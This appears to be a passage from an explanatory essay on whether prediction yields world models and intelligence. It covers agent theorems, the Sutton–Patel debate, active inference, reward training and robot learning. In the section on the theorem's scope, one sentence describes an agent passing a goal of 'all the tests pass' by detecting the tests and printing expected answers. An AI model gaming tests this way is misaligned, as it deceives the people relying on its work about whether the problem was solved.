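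The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and a push opens it with probability P. A robot must press a red or blue button and then push the door 50 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed blue, the door must open more than k times. The robot's choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely. If it chooses blue up to k = 34 and red from k = 35, P must be about 35 in 50, or 0.7. By offering similar choices for every action in every state, one can recover the whole transition model without looking inside the robot.

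The error in each recovered probability is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

- P is the true probability of the transition.
- n is the greatest depth of goal that the agent can handle, counted in sub-goals that it must achieve in order.
- δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often.

The goals about the door have a depth of 101, because each push counts as two sub-goals and the choice of button as one. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, so the recovered probability would be between 0.43 and 0.57. If the agent succeeded only half as often as the best one, the error would still be at most 0.1, so the depth of the goals matters more than a perfect success rate.

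An agent can satisfy the theorem while knowing little about rare events. If a push breaks the hinge once in 1,000 times, the permitted error at the same depth is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability, so the agent could be unaware that the hinge can break.

Richens and colleagues also prove a contrary result for agents that only pursue goals they can reach on the next step. Even if such an agent always acts optimally, we can't use its behaviour to narrow down any single transition probability. If it pushes the door instead of pulling it, we learn only that pushing is more likely to work, which could be true whether the door nearly always opens when pushed or hardly ever does.

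In an experiment with an artificial world of 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as agents learned to handle deeper goals. This held even though each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half, but the guarantee is weaker. For the sticking door with P = 0.5 and no failures, the error can be as large as 0.11 instead of 0.07.

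Cifuentes admits that this extension is odd. It holds even for an agent that receives the same observation in every state, because the goals concern the true states of the world and the agent can reach a state without noticing. With no time limit, the agent can mostly wander at random and needs knowledge only for the first choice. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing the underlying world.

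### Does the theorem apply to a language model?

A base model has no goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it until somebody puts a goal in the prompt. The result for agents that look one step ahead doesn't cover it either, even though it predicts one token at a time, because those agents choose actions to reach a goal immediately. The belief-state experiments also showed that small transformers can represent more about the future than they need to predict the next token.

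An assistant or agent built on a language model comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, since it accepts goals and takes actions, but it still doesn't meet the others well. The theorem requires a finite world whose rules never change and in which every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a world where an agent can delete the only copy of a file. Nor has anyone established that a language model performs well on the whole family of goals in the proof, which must include goals dozens of steps long to give even a fairly loose guarantee.

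Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the environment in which the agent succeeds. An agent that reliably achieved goals requiring many steps in software would have to contain a good model of how software behaves, but might know nothing about kitchens. This fits the restricted-domain view well. Richens and colleagues also point out that the presence of a model in the agent's behaviour doesn't prove that the agent plans with it.

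Cifuentes's remark about observed goals also applies to an agent that aims for "all the tests pass", because this goal is about what appears on the screen. The agent can reach it by writing a correct program, or by detecting the tests and printing the expected answers. Only the first method requires it to know how to solve the problem.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks prediction from text is the wrong starting point. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argued that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world, since the tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them.

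Sutton argues that without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another. Without a right answer, a model can't have prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is an initial belief about what the right answer is. He thinks a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. When a user replies unexpectedly, the model's weights don't change, so it isn't surprised in his sense.

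Patel answered that a model can predict what a user will reply, and that it adjusts within a conversation, for example by abandoning a method that isn't working. Sutton accepted that a model could answer a question about what a user would reply, but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantial sense, because the model wouldn't change if the answer turned out wrong.

Sutton is right that a base model has no goal and that its weights don't change with use. His contrast between what people say and what happens is less convincing, because people also write down what happens, as with the laboratory result in a medical record. His definition also excludes some cases without argument. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that John McCarthy's definition, which Sutton borrows, doesn't specify whose goals count. A servant, for example, can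 show intelligence in pursuing someone else's goals.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel said that they learn a great deal by imitation, and that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Sutton thinks people learn mainly by trial and error, as squirrels do, and that imitation adds only a little. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the right movements.

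Patel and Sutton debated whether training by reward can start from a language model. Patel proposed that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess, so that it gets some answers right and can learn from the results. Sutton replied that methods that learn from experience alone have always eventually outperformed methods built on human knowledge. He claimed that in practice people have become attached to starting from human knowledge, not that this approach has to fail.

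### Active inference

The theory of active inference contradicts Sutton's claim that prediction can't supply a goal. It extends predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, from perception to action. *Active Inference for Learning and Development in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents* explains that an agent can reduce its surprise by revising its model of the world or by acting to make its predictions come true. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to what it senses, which is the same form as log loss.

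Suppose you step outside on a winter morning, and your brain predicts a skin temperature of 33 degrees but senses 28. It could revise its prediction to 28, or you could put on a coat to warm your skin. You put on the coat because some predictions, such as those about body temperature, are very hard to revise and so work as goals.

A common objection is that the best way to avoid surprise would be to sit in a dark, quiet room. The usual reply is that an animal expects to be fed, so a room without food soon becomes very surprising. This reply is fair, but it explains motivation entirely by expectations that evolution built in. A language model has no expectations about its own survival or comfort. During training, only changes to its weights can lower its loss, because it can't affect what text comes next.

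In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) apply this to generative AI. A living thing has to predict the effects of its own actions, so it tests its model of the world every time it moves. They think genuine understanding requires this testing and that passively trained systems don't do it. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that the drive to reduce expected surprise could give an artificial agent a standard of its own, so that things would matter to the agent and not just to its users. It also considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of something that cares, and that actually caring might require a living body.

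In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) argue that a learner who can't experiment is limited to what people know and have expressed. Learning by interaction escapes that limit, but it is slow and expensive, and real machines wear out. Their argument responds to the practical view that how a robot learned may not matter if it can tidy a house, and that enough varied recordings might include every relevant consequence of an action.

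Their argument about the limit is too strong when applied to text, since a model can sometimes predict or infer what no author knew. But it can't separate its true new inferences from its false ones unless something checks them, as reward training does.

### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

For many problems in mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer. In a simple version of the training, the model writes 16 solutions to one problem. Each right solution scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so if four are right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The strength of each change is the distance between the solution's score and the average, which is 0.75 for a right solution and 0.25 for a wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model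 learns nothing from that problem.

This answers much of Sutton's objection, because there is now a right thing to say and the model learns from the consequences of what it said. It should also help with the problem of the two boxes, because a model that invents a fact and then trusts it will tend to get the wrong answer, and training will make it do this less often. When Patel raised this kind of training, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. A proof follows from its assumptions by computation, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned from the world.

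Training on feedback can produce very large gains. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model by reward alone, without first showing it worked solutions. The base model had scored 15.6 per cent on the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics competition, and the trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 71 per cent. Because the weights changed only in response to results, we can credit this gain to learning from them.

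What the model learned is less clear. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

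Take two problems, and suppose that reward training makes a model very good at one but stops it from trying the approach that sometimes solved the other:

| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 20% | 95% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 11% | 47.5% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The reward-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many. The base models could also solve, at least occasionally, almost every problem the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has, while narrowing the range of approaches it tries. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model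 could do.

Two replies appeared within a few months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that the answers in such competitions are often whole numbers, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning if it has hundreds of attempts. They had another model judge the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the reward-trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

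Part of this dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A base model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof that exists, but nobody would say it can therefore prove everything. If it solves a problem once in 256 attempts and can't tell which attempt is right, it can't do much with the solution.

Greater reliability can also make long tasks feasible, because errors compound. If training raises a model's success rate per step from 90 to 99.9 per cent, its chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 90 per cent. Training could therefore enable the model to do something that the base model in practice could not, even without teaching it any new steps.

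Yue and colleagues' result still matters to the question of how much intelligence comes from prediction, because it suggests that next-token training had already produced the pieces of many solutions, as Pachocki's remarks about latent capabilities imply. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that long enough reward training adds new pieces, which is closer to Kaplan's description. These experiments used fairly small models from 2025, and companies now spend much more on reward training, so the balance between the two kinds of training may be different in today's leading systems.

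### Agents that use tools

A model can also act without its weights being trained on the results. In an agent, a program carries out the model's output, such as a search or a line of code, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The result can then affect the model's later actions, even though the weights stay fixed.

Prediction alone can teach some of this. In *Toolformer*, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta (2023) had a language model insert calls to tools, including a calculator and a search engine, into ordinary text. If the text reads "The field measures 37 metres by 24, an area of 888 square metres", a call to the calculator just before the answer makes "888" much easier to predict. Schick's team kept the calls whose results lowered the loss on the words that followed, and trained the model on the text containing them. The model learned when a tool would help, without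 being rewarded for completing tasks.

In *ReAct*, Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights, on household tasks in a simulated home that it explored by typing commands. To put a clean mug on a desk, for instance, it had to search the rooms for a mug, take it to the sink and find the desk. The prompt contained a few worked examples. With the best set of examples, PaLM completed 71 per cent of the tasks when it wrote out reasoning between its actions. Without that reasoning, it completed 45 per cent. A system trained on demonstrations of these tasks completed 37 per cent.

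So a pure predictor with a suitable prompt could pursue a goal over many steps and respond to what it found. It helped that the home was simulated in text and that most of what PaLM needed to know about it, such as where people keep mugs, is common knowledge on the web.

A comparison from 2024 comes closer to isolating the effect of acting, because the model's weights were the same in both conditions. In *SWE-agent*, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 real problems in Python software. The model solved 1.3 per cent of them when it was given some relevant files selected by a program and had to write the correction in one go. It solved 12.5 per cent when it could open files, make edits, run the code and read the error messages.

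Both figures are very low by today's standards, but the ratio is informative. Some of the gain comes from better information, because the agent could look for the right file, and some from far more computation. The rest comes from feedback, because a model that can run its code doesn't have to predict whether the code works. The best scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games also depend on feedback, since the player can discover the rules only by acting and seeing what happens.

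Acting also carries risks. A wrong command can delete files, whereas a wrong sentence in a chat does harm only if somebody believes it. The agent also has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, so errors can compound in the world as well as in the text.

### Turning movements into tokens

A robot arm's movements are continuous, but a program can divide them into steps. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divides the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps. If a hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step covers about 0.08 centimetres, and a move of 2.5 centimetres to the right falls in step 160. A few such numbers describe the change in the hand's position and angle, and how far to close the gripper. The network outputs these numbers as tokens, as it does words, and learns from human demonstrations with the usual log loss. Researchers call such a network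 a vision-language-action model.

This coding has a weakness when a robot records its movements often. At 50 times a second, each movement is almost the same as the one before, so a network can get a low loss by copying the last token without learning anything about the task. In *FAST*, Karl Pertsch and colleagues (2025) addressed this by compressing about a second of movement at a time, with a method like the one used in JPEG images, before turning it into tokens. This removes the repetition, so each remaining token carries more information about what to do.

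RT-2 also suggests that training on web data can help a robot handle unfamiliar situations. An earlier model, RT-1, had learned from the same robot demonstrations but hadn't trained on web-scale text and images. In their developers' tests, both succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of trials and RT-1 in 32 per cent. RT-2 was also a much larger network, so the web data may not account for the whole difference.

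The web data helped RT-2 decide what to move but didn't teach it any new movements. RT-2 could pick up an object that no demonstration had included, because it had seen such objects in pictures, but it could only use the kinds of motion in the demonstrations.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is based on LeCun's method of predicting representations instead of pixels. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of video without action labels. Meta then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including data on the arm's movements. This network predicts how a given arm movement will change the representation of the scene.

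The user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The program uses the model to predict the outcomes of many short sequences of movements and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again. Transformer notes that the robot could move objects it had never seen.

The developers tested it in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations and had trained on recordings from the same collection:

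| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

There were only ten trials per task in each laboratory, so the exact percentages mean little. For the last two tasks, the robot also received photographs of the intermediate stages, which may be why they look easier than grasping. But the lead over Octo is wide, which is consistent with the idea that a transition model works better than imitation in an unfamiliar room. Unlike the transition model, though, Octo was not trained on a million hours of video, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

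V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 16,000 times as much passive video as data about actions. If so little data about actions can make knowledge from passive video usable, the gaps that such video leaves may be easy to fill. However, the tasks were very simple, and the model succeeded in grasping a box only 25 per cent of the time, far less often than a toddler would.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

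Later vision-language-action models do much more. In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data, where it cleaned up kitchens and bedrooms. The company varied the number of homes used for training. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. As with the taxi routes, variety in the training data made a large difference. Leaving out the web data reduced performance most when the robot faced unfamiliar kinds of objects, which agrees with the results for RT-2.

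π0.5 learned by prediction from demonstrations and other recordings, and it didn't learn from its own successes and failures. Its successor π*0.6, from November 2025, did. The robot first learned from demonstrations and then practised, while people stepped in to correct some of its mistakes. A second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed from any point in a task. If an action left the robot better placed than this network had expected, the program labelled it as good, and training taught the robot to prefer such actions.

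On the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. Part of the gain may come from the human corrections, which are a kind of demonstration that starts from the robot's own mistakes. They resemble the training that Ortega and colleagues recommended, in which an expert says what to do in the situation the learner's own actions have led to.

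The practice made the robot better at the tasks it practised, but the company didn't show that it would help with other tasks. An espresso machine also gives a fairly clear result within a few minutes. Learning from results will be much harder for a robot tending a garden, where a pruning mistake may not show until the following spring.
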